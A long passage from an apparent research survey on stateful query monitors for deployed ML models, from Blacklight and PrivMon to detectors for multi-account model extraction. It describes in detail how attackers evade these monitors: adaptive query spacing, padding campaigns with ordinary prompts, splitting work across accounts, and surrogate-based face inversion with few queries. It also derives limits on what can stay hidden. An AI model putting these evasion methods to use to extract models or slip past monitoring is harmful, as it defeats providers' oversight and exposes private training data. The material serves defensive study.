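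The researchers also tested the detector against attackers who disguise each query. The most successful attacker used a neural network that redraws the image so that it looks different to the detector but usually keeps its label. It succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 alarms on average. If the detector had compared images by pixel distance instead of using the encoder, the same attacker would have triggered only 12.

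Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would raise a false alarm if a customer sent them in random order. Because this rate is per query rather than per account, a customer who sent 1,000 unrelated photographs would have about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if alarms were independent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

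### Blacklight and the shared memory

Banning accounts works only if new accounts are expensive. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an attacker changes account after every ban. The 2019 detector stopped six of the attacker's 328 queries. The model answered the other 322, which were enough to finish the attack.

Their own detector, Blacklight, ignores accounts. It compares each query with recent queries from all customers, and the provider rejects the query if it finds a match. To make this fast enough, it reduces each image to a short fingerprint:

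1. It adds a secret random number, called a salt, to each pixel value and rounds the result down into coarse bands. The default band is 50 units wide on a scale of 0 to 255. Leaving out the salt, the values 130 and 134 both fall in band 2, so the small change between them disappears.
2. It lays the pixels out in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one value at a time. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
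3. It applies a one-way hash to each window. A hash turns the window into a number that nobody can feasibly turn back, and a change to any value in the window gives an unrelated number.
4. It sorts the hashes and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. If more than 25 of the 50 also appear in any one stored fingerprint, it flags the query.

Changing one value enough to move it into another band affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so two images that differ in only a few places usually share most of their fingerprint. An attacker can't easily target the 50 hashes that make up the fingerprint, because predicting which hashes will rank highest requires the secret salt.

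Blacklight detected all eight attacks that Li and colleagues ran against four image classifiers, usually within two to eight queries, though the Boundary attack took 18 to 42. It flagged more than 96% of the queries in every attack except Boundary, where the share fell to about 64% on three of the classifiers. When the provider rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. With a million stored queries, Blacklight checked a small image in 4 to 8 milliseconds, compared with 12 seconds for the 2019 detector and 3.4 seconds for PRADA when the researchers put all customers' queries into a single store.

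Blacklight's false alarm rate was below 0.1% for distinct test images. It averaged 0.37% for photographs that Flickr returned for the same search term, such as "teapot" or "pier", and 1.74% for frames from YouTube videos of faces. Before the Flickr and YouTube tests, the researchers removed exact duplicates, which averaged about 1,000 of the 80,000 Flickr photographs for each term. Identical images have identical fingerprints, so counting them would have raised the Flickr figure to roughly 1.6%. The rate could be much higher on a real service. When a picture goes viral, thousands of people may submit it to the same moderation system in an afternoon, and Blacklight would reject every copy after the first, even though the submissions are harmless. The provider could safely return the original answer for exact copies, but cropped or recompressed versions would be harder to handle.

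### What happened when the attacks adapted

Li and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers, including one who knew Blacklight's main settings except the salt. That attacker changed each query enough to get past the detector, but the changes were so large that the answers no longer helped, and no attack succeeded.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who uses the detector's rejections to learn roughly how different two queries must be to avoid rejection, then spaces the queries just that far apart. If the provider still rejects a query, the attacker replaces it with another. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the provider uses.

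They adapted six published attacks in this way and tried them on four stateful defences. Every combination of defence and dataset fell to at least one attack with a success rate of 99% or more. Against Blacklight, all six had scored 0% in their original form on each of these classifiers:

| What the model classifies | Success of the six adapted attacks | Average queries in a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
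| Small photographs, ten classes | 81% to 99% | 145 to 3,302 |
| Larger photographs, 1,000 classes | 38% to 100% | 173 to 37,924 |
| Faces of 307 people | 73% to 100% | 167 to 31,512 |

Blacklight still made some attacks more expensive. NES on the small photographs needed about 1,540 queries, compared with about 900 on an undefended model. At typical prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the extra queries cost less than a dollar. The largest extra cost that Feng and colleagues report is about $18.

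Stricter settings did not stop the adapted attacks. Setting Blacklight to flag queries even when they were less alike raised its false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million images, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time because the attacker spaced the queries further apart. Combining Blacklight with a second stateful defence left success rates between 63% and 95%. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* treats the trade-off between catching attacks and not flagging legitimate customers as fundamental to stateful defences.

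Attackers could defeat the 2019 detector without a clever attack. By 2023, attacks had become efficient enough that even their original versions could finish using 2 to 21 accounts, far fewer than the hundreds used in the earlier tests.

There is some evidence that text has the same weakness. Li and colleagues also built a text version of Blacklight, which replaces each word with its embedding before making the fingerprint. It stopped all three attacks they tried on a film-review classifier. Feng and colleagues then adapted an attack that succeeded against it 78% of the time, but the attack changed about a fifth of the words on average, which many readers would notice.

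### Watching how the queries change

Later detectors track how a series of queries progresses, as well as how similar the queries are. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) uses the order in which related queries arrive. *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) compares the changes an attacker makes between queries. These changes can follow a pattern even when the queries differ enough to pass a similarity test.

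*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) starts from the problem that similarity alone can't distinguish an attack from innocent near-copies, such as the thousands of almost identical pictures a fixed security camera produces. An attacker chooses each picture to push the model's confidence in a particular direction, so the confidence should drift over time. The researchers expect the model's confidence on the camera's pictures to fluctuate without a trend.

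Their detector first groups similar queries, using a looser and more heavily randomised relative of Blacklight's matching. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector lists the model's confidence in the label it gave to the first of them, and runs the Ljung-Box test on the list:

Q = n(n + 2) Σₖ rₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of scores and rₖ is the correlation between each score and the one k places earlier. A large Q means the scores depend on earlier ones. For example, ten scores that fall in equal steps have r₁ = 0.7. Using only that first correlation, Q is 6.5. Independent scores would reach that value only about 1% of the time. If the same ten scores arrived in random order, r₁ would average −0.1, which gives a Q of about 0.1.

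Lee and colleagues tested runs of 50 queries on two classifiers, with 100 runs of each kind:

| Detector | Attack runs flagged | Camera runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 100 and 100 | 100 and 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned to reduce errors | 53 and 41 | 0 and 0 |
| New detector | 100 and 100 | 0 and 0 |

Blacklight does far worse on the camera pictures than on the YouTube frames. This is probably partly because of how the flags are counted, since a few flagged pictures may be enough to flag a whole run. A fixed camera also records the same background all day.

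The new detector's result is good but probably slightly overstated. Harmless images, such as those from a street camera at dusk, would also produce scores that drift steadily. The detector also needs a model that returns confidence scores. An encoder returns only an embedding, so using the detector there would require a substitute for its second stage.

The evidence that it resists adaptive attackers is weaker. Lee and colleagues ran two of Feng's adapted attacks against the first stage, with 20 images per classifier, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. However, on the small photographs, both attacks also had a 0% success rate against ordinary Blacklight, compared with the 82% and 98% that Feng and colleagues had reported. Either Lee's versions of the attacks were weaker or the conditions were harder. Lee and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knows about the second stage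 and tries to break up the trend in the scores.

### What a provider can do after an alarm

Detecting a suspicious query is only half of the defence, and Feng's attack succeeded by exploiting the other half, the provider's response. Each response has a different price and reveals something different:

| Response | Cost to the attacker | Cost to an innocent user | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
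| Reject the query | One wasted query | One missing answer | Immediately, that this query looked suspicious |
| Ban the account | A new account | Loss of the service | That some recent query looked suspicious |
| Limit the rate | Time, or more accounts | Delay | That the account is under suspicion |
| Demand computation | Computing time for each answer | Usually a little computing time | Roughly how suspicious each query looks |
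| Degrade the answers | Wasted queries, and work to spot bad answers | Wrong answers without warning | Nothing at first |

Li and colleagues chose rejection because wrongly blocking a query does little harm. A customer who loses one answer in a thousand may hardly notice. But rejection stops an attack only if the detector catches nearly all of the attacker's queries, and it immediately shows the attacker whether each query was detected.

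Banning an account reveals less about the detector. Chen and colleagues estimated that an attacker who let accounts be banned to study the detector would learn about 5.6 bits of information from each, enough to distinguish roughly 50 possibilities. Delaying the ban reduces this further. If the provider bans accounts only when their query count reaches a power of two, an attacker who triggers an alarm at query 51 keeps getting answers until query 64 and can't tell which query caused the ban. No account then reveals more than 4.4 bits, provided that nobody sends more than about a million queries. However, the attacker gets more answers from each account and may need only half as many accounts. Bans are also the harshest response for a customer flagged by mistake.

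Slowing down a flagged account is gentler, but like any rate limit it does little against attacks that need few queries. One of Feng's adapted attacks on the small photographs took 218 queries on average, so at a hypothetical limit of 100 a day it would finish on the third day.

A provider can also make the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read each answer, as Dziedzic and colleagues (2022) do in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*. In a typical puzzle, the computer searches for a number whose hash begins with a certain count of zeros. Each extra binary zero doubles the expected work, while the server can check the solution almost instantly. Dziedzic and colleagues use tools from differential privacy to estimate how much information the queries reveal about the model, and set the difficulty accordingly. They report that this raised the computing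 effort of extraction by up to 100 times, and that of regular users by no more than two times.

With this approach, the provider doesn't have to decide whether somebody is an attacker. It can increase the required computation gradually, so an innocent customer with unusual data has to do more but still gets correct answers. However, an attacker whose queries look ordinary does only the ordinary amount of computation, and one with plenty of hardware may not mind doing more. Dziedzic and colleagues designed the scheme against extraction, so their figures don't show how it would affect an attack that needs only a few queries.

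Degraded answers keep an attacker from noticing, at least for a while, that they have been detected. In the test by Mei and colleagues, random labels made a stolen copy of a model useless, and other schemes, such as QUEEN, alter the outputs more subtly. Li and colleagues decided against false answers for Blacklight because convincing ones take more computation and record-keeping. Feng and colleagues add that an attacker could study the spread of the answers to work out which are random. Random labels can also make an attack succeed. If somebody sends the same photo twice and the second answer is a random wrong label, the unaltered photo has become an adversarial example. Degraded answers are arguably the worst response for honest customers, because a doctor or a bank that receives a wrong answer has no reason to doubt it.

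### What the memory reveals about other users

All these detectors keep a record of customers' queries. Chen and colleagues note that storing queries for longer than necessary is a privacy risk. Their detector stores embeddings instead of images, mainly to save space and make it harder for attackers to disguise their queries. This reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, because embedding inversion can recover private content from stored embeddings. Blacklight stores salted hashes, which are much harder to reverse than embeddings.

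A shared store can also leak information without a break-in. Suppose a journalist has uploaded a confidential document to a service that rejects near-copies from any account. Someone with a similar document can submit it from a new account, and a rejection suggests that another customer recently sent something very like it. Feng and colleagues use this same reaction to test whether a defence shares its memory between accounts.

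*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti et al., 2023) identifies four kinds of component around a model that can leak private data, one of which is a filter on incoming queries. It shows that such components can expose what other users asked, even when the model itself leaks nothing.

This leak is limited because the snooper needs a good guess at the content, although the match doesn't have to be exact, so a draft or an earlier version of the document might be enough. Each attempt also goes into the store, so the snooper learns nothing by trying the same document again until the provider clears the store. Blacklight assumes that this happens every day or two.

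Keeping a separate store for each account would close the leak, but attackers could then escape detection by changing accounts, the weakness that Blacklight's shared memory was meant to fix. The same dilemma applies to chatbots. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) argues that a stateful monitor for language models must cover all users' traffic, because an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. A provider could weaken the signal by delaying its response, which would let more attack queries through, or by occasionally rejecting queries at random, which would block more legitimate ones.

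## Would these defences notice an attempt to reconstruct training data?

Researchers built most of these detectors to catch people trying to copy a model or find adversarial examples. Attempts to reconstruct training data leave different traces, and some leave none.

White-box attacks leave no trace with the provider, however often they run the model. One such attack, PPA, runs the model about 24,000 times to reconstruct one person's face, according to *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

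Black-box attacks work by querying the model. Some need its confidence scores, while others need only the label, which for a face-recognition model is a person's name. The best-known attacks of both kinds send tens of thousands of queries for each person they reconstruct.

### Generate a face, score it, adjust it

Fredrikson and colleagues' black-box attack changed an image pixel by pixel. Newer attacks use a generator, a neural network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic face. The attacker trains the generator on public photographs of other people, then searches for a latent vector whose face the model under attack classifies as the target. Most of the queries therefore look like ordinary portraits.

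RLB-MI, from Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, trains a second network, the agent, to do the searching. Each round goes as follows:

1. The attacker draws a random latent vector s.
2. The agent takes s and proposes another latent vector, a.
3. The attacker mixes the two: s′ = αs + (1 − α)a. A larger α gives more varied faces.
4. The generator draws one face from s′ and one from a, and the attacker sends both to the model.
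5. The attacker turns the model's confidence scores into a reward and adjusts the agent so that its later proposals earn more.

The reward is

R = 2 log p(s′) + 2 log p(a) + 8 log max(ε, p(s′) − q(s′))

Here p is the model's confidence that the face belongs to the target, q is its highest confidence in anyone else, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm defined. Suppose s′ and a give the same face. If the model is 30% confident in the target and 20% in the runner-up, the reward is −23.2. At 90% and 5%, it rises to −1.7. The heavily weighted last term favours faces that the model is less likely to mistake for somebody else's.

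Han and colleagues ran 40,000 rounds per person with two faces in each round, which gives the 80,000 queries that Li, Zhang and colleagues list for the attack. The attack probably needs only half that many. The main experiments set α to 0, which makes s′ and a identical, so an attacker could send each face once and use the score twice.

Han and colleagues judged the reconstructions with a separate face recogniser trained on the private photographs. Across three models of 1,000 celebrities each, it matched the reconstruction to the right person 66% to 80% of the time. A leading white-box attack scored 70% to 77%, so an attacker without the parameters loses little accuracy, and the main disadvantage is needing more queries. The attacker also needs suitable public photographs. RLB-MI's accuracy on one of these models fell from 79% to 43% when the generator was trained on a different collection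 of faces.

### When the model returns only a name

Hiding the model's confidence scores doesn't stop BREP-MI. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, this attack generates faces from points on a small sphere around the current latent vector. If the model labels every face as the target, the attacker enlarges the sphere. If it labels some faces as other people, the attacker moves away from those points, further into the region that the model assigns to the target.

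BREP-MI reached 58% to 73% accuracy on the same three celebrity models. It needs about 57,000 queries per person on average (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *PrivMon*). To get the starting face it needs, the attacker sends random faces until the model labels one as the target. Han and colleagues point out that this search may never succeed for some people.

### What an operator could look for

Both attacks eventually send thousands of pictures of what looks like the same person, so a near-duplicate check has many similar images to detect. Comparing the images' embeddings is more likely to work than comparing their pixels, which may fail because a small step in the latent vector can change many pixels while the face stays recognisably the same.

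A query audit might pass the early faces, which are varied and fairly realistic. The later faces converge on one person, so a window of queries from that account would be unusually uniform. The MMD audit should give such a window a high score, because MMD rises as the queries within a window become more similar. This is a prediction, since Liu and colleagues tested that audit only against extraction.

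### A direct test against inversion

Ko and colleagues did test query detection against inversion. Their system, PrivMon, works much like Chen and colleagues' stateful detector. It compares each new image with the last 5,000 queries from all users, using hashing to speed up the search. It measures the distance between images using the internal features of AlexNet, an older image-recognition network. If the average distance to the two nearest matches is too small, PrivMon refuses to answer. Chen and colleagues averaged over the 50 nearest.

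The researchers ran BREP-MI against 100 people from each of the face collections FaceScrub and CelebA, and mixed the attack queries with benign ones. They compared PrivMon with Blacklight and with a version of PrivMon that uses raw pixels instead of AlexNet's features. The separation score in the table is the chance that a random attack query looks more suspicious than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

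| Defence | Separation score, FaceScrub | Separation score, CelebA | Attack success, FaceScrub | Attack success, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 65% | 89% |
| Blacklight | 0.52 | 0.53 | 6% | 12% |
| Raw pixels | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1% | 4% |
| PrivMon | 0.70 | 0.93 | 10% | 12% |

(Ko and colleagues' discussion credits Blacklight with the 1% and 4%, but their detailed results give those figures to the raw-pixel version.)

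Blacklight can hardly tell attack queries from benign ones, yet it stops nearly all of the attacks because, in the tests of attack success, the attacker gives up as soon as the system rejects a query. BREP-MI starts with a very small sphere, so the first faces it submits are almost identical and even a poor detector flags one of them. PrivMon raised its first alarm within about the first 260 of the 57,000 queries.

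A real attacker wouldn't give up after one refusal. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that one could leave out the near-identical faces at the start, and that the queries are then harder to detect. The separation scores are therefore a better guide to how well the detectors would handle a persistent attacker. By those scores, PrivMon is good on CelebA and mediocre on FaceScrub, and Blacklight is close to useless.

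Ko and colleagues tested attackers who knew how PrivMon worked. One discarded any face too similar to an earlier query, and another also altered each face to move it away from the others in AlexNet's features. PrivMon flagged none of their queries, but the attacks mostly failed. Their success rate fell from 70% to between 12% and 16% on FaceScrub, and from 90% to 12% or less on CelebA. BREP-MI needs to query many similar faces to work out which way to move, and these attackers avoided doing that.

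This is the best evidence that monitoring queries can hinder inversion, because the defence forced the attackers to make their own method less effective. The protection may not last, since Blacklight also withstood its designers' adaptive attacks until Feng and colleagues tried better ones.

In the tests, PrivMon wrongly refused 0.1% of benign queries on FaceScrub and almost none on CelebA. PrivMon can process 546,000 small images a day, and at that volume a 0.1% rate would mean about 550 wrongly refused queries daily. The real figure could be higher, because PrivMon refuses similar images even when they come from different honest users. Ko and colleagues expect this to be rare, but a face-recognition service repeatedly receives images of the same people.

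### Audits designed for privacy attacks

At least two designs apply a query audit to privacy attacks, but neither comes with detection rates for inversion. One is *Detection of privacy attacks on machine learning models* (Jia, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a patent granted to HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems. It describes a system that records a model's internal activations for a group of queries and measures how far their distribution is from that of normal queries. The system then repeats the measurement for each label the model predicts, and raises an alarm only if both distances are large. The second measurement should prevent false alarms for customers whose traffic is repetitive but innocent, such as surveillance video.

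The patent claims few false alarms but gives no figures. The second measurement may also have a weakness. Inversion is meant to produce faces that resemble the target's training photographs, so the distance for that label could shrink as the attack succeeds. The attack might then look like the surveillance video.

*ML Defense* (Hou, Qian and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the opposite test. Its system estimates what a user could have learned from the answers so far, and starts refusing queries when this becomes too similar to the training data. This makes sense for privacy, but it may also block customers whose data closely resembles the training data, who are often the ones the model serves best. The main result the paper highlights is for membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The defence cut that attack's accuracy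 to 52%, about the same as guessing.

### Copying the model first, and using fewer queries

An attacker can avoid most of the repetitive queries by training a copy of the model, called a surrogate, and inverting the copy offline. LOKT does this with labels alone. According to Zhou and colleagues, the attacker has the model label generated faces, trains surrogates on those labels, and then runs a white-box attack on the surrogates. The attacker can use the same queries for every person they want to reconstruct, and the provider never receives the long series of similar faces.

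SMILE, the attack that Li, Zhang and colleagues introduced, combines a surrogate with a short search on the real model. A simple surrogate worked badly, even with 10,000 queries. They traced this to generated faces being spread unevenly across the people a model is trained to recognise. When they sent 20,000 generated faces to a model of 8,631 people, about 66% of those people received no matches and only 9% received five or more, so the surrogate had almost no data on most people.

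SMILE needs fewer answers from the target model. The attacker takes a face recogniser that someone else has trained and retrains only its last layers, using three classifiers that learn to complement one another. A white-box attack on this surrogate produces a promising face, which the attacker then refines with about 1,000 queries to the target model.

| Attack | What the model returns | Queries shared by all targets | Queries for each person | Total for 50 people |
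|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | Confidence scores | 100,000 | 20,000 | 1.1 million |
| RLB-MI | Confidence scores | None | 80,000 | 4 million |
| BREP-MI | Name only | None reported | About 57,000 | About 2.9 million |
| SMILE | Confidence scores | 2,500 | 1,000 | 52,500 |

(MIRROR is an older attack that breeds latent vectors with a genetic algorithm.)

Reconstructing one person's face takes 3,500 queries with SMILE, less than a twentieth of RLB-MI's 80,000. At Li, Zhang and colleagues' price of $0.001 per call, the bill falls from $80 to $3.50. They also report that SMILE reconstructs faces better than earlier black-box attacks. *PPO-MI* (2025) also claims to reduce the number of queries, using a different form of reinforcement learning.

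Li, Zhang and colleagues remark that a provider could easily spot the many similar faces that older attacks send, but they don't test this. Their own attack sends far fewer similar faces. The first 2,500 are random, so few of them should be near-duplicates. Only the final 1,000 home in on one person, fewer than the 1,500 queries in one of Liu and colleagues' audit windows.

An attacker who needs fewer queries can also spread them out more easily. Ko and colleagues calculated that a BREP-MI attacker who sent only one query per 5,000-query window, to keep PrivMon from comparing them, would need about 514 days to reconstruct one person. At the same rate, SMILE's 1,000 refining queries would take about nine days. Returning only names would block SMILE in this form, because it needs confidence scores, but would not block LOKT.

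### Reconstructing an encoder's training data

An encoder's output gives an attacker less guidance than a classifier's. A face classifier returns a score for each person it was trained to recognise, and the attacker can look for an image that raises one of those scores. An encoder returns an unlabelled vector, so the attacker needs another way to tell whether a reconstruction is getting closer to a training image.

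*Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers* (2024) presents an attack on face recognisers that lack the final layer, which assigns names. Such a model is in effect an encoder. The attack is less accurate than attacks on complete models, but it still recovers some information about the people in the training data.

LeakyCLIP, a 2025 attack, targets CLIP, an encoder that gives images and their captions similar embeddings. The attacker uses the caption of a training image as the target and searches for a picture whose embedding is close to the caption's. The method fine-tunes the encoder and uses its gradients, so the attacker needs white-box access, which anyone can get by downloading a free version of CLIP.

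An attacker could in principle use RLB-MI's loop against an encoder available only through an API, with the similarity between two embeddings as the score. The provider would then receive a series of related images, much like the ones PrivMon looks for. The evidence applies less directly to text encoders, because Ko and colleagues tested only images and left language to future work.

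## What happens when attackers are patient or divide the work among many accounts?

Most of the detectors described so far examine each account separately, so an attacker can avoid them by dividing the work until every account looks ordinary. Blacklight and PrivMon do compare queries across accounts, but they look for near-identical queries, so they can miss someone who copies a language model by sending thousands of different questions. In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) proposed a monitor that estimates how much of a model several colluding users have recovered together. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), distillers have since used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million answers from the company's Claude models, or roughly 700 per account.

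Providers first try to link such accounts through payment details, network addresses and devices. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, assumes this has failed and examines what a provider can still learn from the queries alone. The study covers only extraction, but an attacker could divide an inversion attack in the same way. Fifty accounts sending 33 queries a week each, the volume Khilar tested, would send SMILE's 3,500 queries in just over two weeks.

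### Fifty colluders in real chat traffic

Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each IP address as an account because WildChat has no account names. Khilar added 50 colluders, accounts that work together on one campaign, to each week's traffic. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, and each sent about as many as a typical ordinary account. In most tests, they asked maths questions from MetaMathQA, a generated dataset for training language models.

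Khilar developed the detectors on 24 weeks of traffic. Repeated tuning on the same weeks makes results look better than they are, so Khilar froze every setting and ran the detectors once on 17 later weeks, using the preceding 31 weeks as history. Across the whole project, Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments, and 74 failed.

The basic detector, called the two-scale test, looks for a group of accounts whose queries depart from normal traffic in the same way. The group gets a high score if its queries concentrate on a broad topic without including many near-duplicates. These are results from the development weeks, with every threshold set to give false alarms 1% of the time:

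| Campaign | Two-scale test | MMD audit | Account-by-account test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated maths questions | 93% | 60% | 1% or less |
| Generated programming tasks | 62% | 32% | 0% |
| Generated instructions on many topics | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Real users' prompts, chosen at random | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| False alarms | 0.7% | 11.6% | 5.3% |

Testing accounts one by one catches almost nothing, because any student could ask 33 maths questions in a week. Fifty such accounts in the same week are harder to explain as ordinary use, and a test of the whole group can add up their small deviations. On the 17 untouched weeks, Khilar's three group detectors caught the maths campaign 86% to 100% of the time, with a false-alarm rate just under 2%.

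The MMD audit raised far more false alarms in Khilar's tests than in Liu and colleagues' tests, probably because Khilar used whole weeks of traffic instead of random draws. Thresholds that Khilar set once on early weeks raised false alarms in 12% of later innocent weeks. False alarm rates became usable only when Khilar compared each week with whole past weeks. Shuffling queries or accounts to imitate normal traffic doesn't work, because it removes the groups of similar users that cause false alarms.

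When the two-scale test raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders. However, it flagged only 12% to 31% of the colluders, so banning those accounts would leave most of the colluders active.

### Why ordinary users set the limit

Students with the same assignment are one source of benign coordination, and a company's script that sends similar prompts from several accounts is another. If a detector picks out the most coordinated group each week, it will always find one, whether or not anyone is attacking. The detector catches a campaign only when

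campaign's score > B

Here, if the provider accepts a 1% false-alarm rate, B is the score that the most distinctive innocent group stays below in 99% of weeks. Khilar calls B the benign-coordination barrier. It depends only on innocent traffic, so a provider can measure it before seeing an attack. In one set of tests with 250 accounts, the most distinctive group in an innocent window typically scored about 1.3, but B was about 3.3 because users were unusually coordinated in a few windows.

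One tight-knit group of innocent users can be enough to hide an attack campaign. In Khilar's simulation of 100 accounts querying an image classifier, the detection rate fell from 100% to zero when the innocent users were made more coordinated, with about one tight cluster of their queries in each window. These clusters were roughly three to six times as concentrated as the attackers' queries. In theory, the detection threshold should also be higher for larger services, because they have more innocent groups. In the WildChat data, however, the two-scale test's threshold stayed about the same as the number of accounts grew.

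An attacker who perfectly imitates an innocent group faces even less risk. Suppose an innocent group whose queries have the same statistical pattern as the campaign's appears in a share π of weeks. Any test will flag the campaign and that group at the same rate, so a test with a false-alarm rate of at most α has a detection rate of at most α/π. If the group appears in 10% of weeks and the provider allows false alarms in 1%, the provider will catch the campaign at most 10% of the time.

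If the campaign differs even slightly from innocent traffic, evidence accumulates over time. The average wait for the best possible test is about

ln(1/α) / D weeks

where D measures how different the weekly scores are with and without the campaign. For α = 1%, the top of the fraction is 4.6. A campaign with D = 1 lasts about five weeks before the test detects it, and one with D = 0.1 lasts about 46. The formula assumes that the campaign continues at the same level and that each week's score is independent of the others. Under those conditions, an imperfect disguise gives the attacker more time but doesn't hide the campaign for ever.

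### How the hollowed detector judges whether accounts move together

Attackers can disguise a campaign by mixing in ordinary queries. When real users' prompts made up half of each colluder's traffic, the two-scale test's detection rate fell from 85% to between 21% and 24% on the development weeks, and to zero on the untouched weeks.

Padding works because the two-scale test gives more weight to accounts that deviate strongly from normal. Khilar's "hollowed" detector instead considers only the direction in which each account deviates:

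1. It turns an account's queries into embeddings and summarises them as a single list of numbers, a fingerprint of the topics the account asks about.
2. It subtracts the fingerprint expected from the previous four weeks of normal traffic and adjusts for how much each topic usually varies. The remainder is the account's deviation.
3. It subtracts the average deviation across all accounts that week, which removes trends that everyone shares.
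4. It computes the cosine similarity between the deviations of every pair of accounts, so a small deviation counts as much as a large one. The detector leaves out each account's similarity to itself. This empties the diagonal of the table of similarities and gives the method its name.
5. It finds the strongest shared direction in the table, known mathematically as the top eigenvector, and selects the fewest accounts that carry half of its weight.
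6. It gives this group a two-scale score, and raises an alarm if the score is higher than 99% of those from past weeks.

An invented example shows why this helps. Ten colluders each deviate from normal by 4 units in the same direction. An innocent student who asks only about chemistry deviates by 10 units in a direction that nobody else shares. If the colluders make half their traffic ordinary queries, their deviations shrink to 2 units each.

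| | Strength without hollowing | Strength with hollowing |
|---|---|---|
| Ten colluders, no padding | 10 × 4² = 160 | 9 |
| Ten colluders, half padding | 10 × 2² = 40 | 9 |
| One chemistry student | 1 × 10² = 100 | 0 |

Without hollowing, padding makes the student look more suspicious than the colluders, so the detector selects the wrong account. With hollowing, each colluder's account matches nine others, while the student's matches none. Real accounts are noisier because padding also pulls each one in a random direction, so padding still weakens the signal somewhat.

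The table shows results from the 17 untouched weeks, in windows of 64 to 252 accounts. The multi-outlier detector is a version of the hollowed detector that scores up to 20 groups instead of only the strongest.

| Traffic | Two-scale | Hollowed | Multi-outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent windows | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Maths campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Maths campaign, half padding | 0% | 57% | 0% |
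| Innocent benchmark test from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Innocent benchmark test from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

The hollowed detector caught 50% to 57% of padded campaigns, depending on which queries Khilar drew for them. It caught 89% with a different encoder, and 96% in windows that also included less active accounts. The multi-outlier detector caught none because scoring more groups gives innocent users more chances to score highly, which raises the threshold.

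Decoys were also less effective against the hollowed detector. Khilar simulated a 50-account campaign that concentrated its most distinctive queries in five accounts. Without hollowing, the detector flagged those five and none of the other 45, so the attacker had in effect chosen which accounts to lose. The hollowed detector flagged about half of the 45.

None of the detectors can tell an attack from a legitimate evaluation. Companies often test a model by sending it a standard set of questions, and when ten innocent accounts did this with maths problems, the detectors flagged them as often as they flagged the attackers. Khilar designed the two-scale test to recognise generated questions, but on the development weeks it caught human-written maths questions more often than generated ones (94% against 79%). The test responds to any coordinated group asking about a topic that ordinary users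 rarely ask about. An alarm therefore justifies an investigation, but not an automatic ban.

### How many useful queries can hide

The campaign that is hardest to detect consists of real users' prompts, with the useful ones sent more often than usual. In WildChat, a share p = 1.48% of ordinary queries fall in the maths topics that the attacker wants. An attacker who sends n queries in the normal proportions gets pn useful answers without differing from anyone else. If the attacker raises the useful share from p to c, each query gives the monitor, on average,

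c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p))

units of evidence. When c is only slightly above p, this is close to (c − p)² / (2p(1 − p)). Over n queries, the total has to stay below ln(1/α), which is 4.6 for a 1% false-alarm rate. The number of extra useful queries is n(c − p), so the most the attacker can add is about

√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

Over twelve weeks at 1,640 queries a week, n is 19,680. The attacker gets 0.0148 × 19,680 = 291 useful queries free and can add √(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.6) ≈ 51 more. The number of extra queries grows with the square root of n, so an attacker who continues four times as long gets four times as many free queries, about 1,165, but only twice as many extra ones, about 103.

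The law describes an ideal monitor that already knows which accounts to watch, and real monitors are much weaker. Khilar tested a campaign in which half of the prompts, about 820 a week, were useful. At that share, the formula gives 1.4 units of evidence per query, so the ideal monitor would need only three or four queries to detect the campaign. Khilar's three group detectors caught it in at most 4% of weeks. The figure of 51 is the limit on what attackers could hide from a perfect monitor, and they can currently hide far more from real ones.

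Khilar also considers a monitor that can tell which accounts belong to maths users but not which of those users are colluding. Maths users make up 0.25% of WildChat's accounts, or 250 in a population of 100,000. An attacker could hide about 14 more accounts among them for twelve weeks. This limit also grows with the square root of the number of accounts, so an attacker could hide about twice as many colluders on a service four times as large.

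### What stealth costs the attacker

A hidden campaign is worthwhile only if the attacker still learns something from it. To measure this, Khilar trained a small language model, SmolLM2-360M, on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected. Before training, this student model solved 3.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. These are the results for campaigns of 3,000 queries:

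| Campaign | Gain in percentage points | Weekly detection by the hollowed detector |
|---|---|---|
| Generated maths questions | 10.4 | 100% |
| Half maths, half natural prompts | 7.6 | 50% to 57% |
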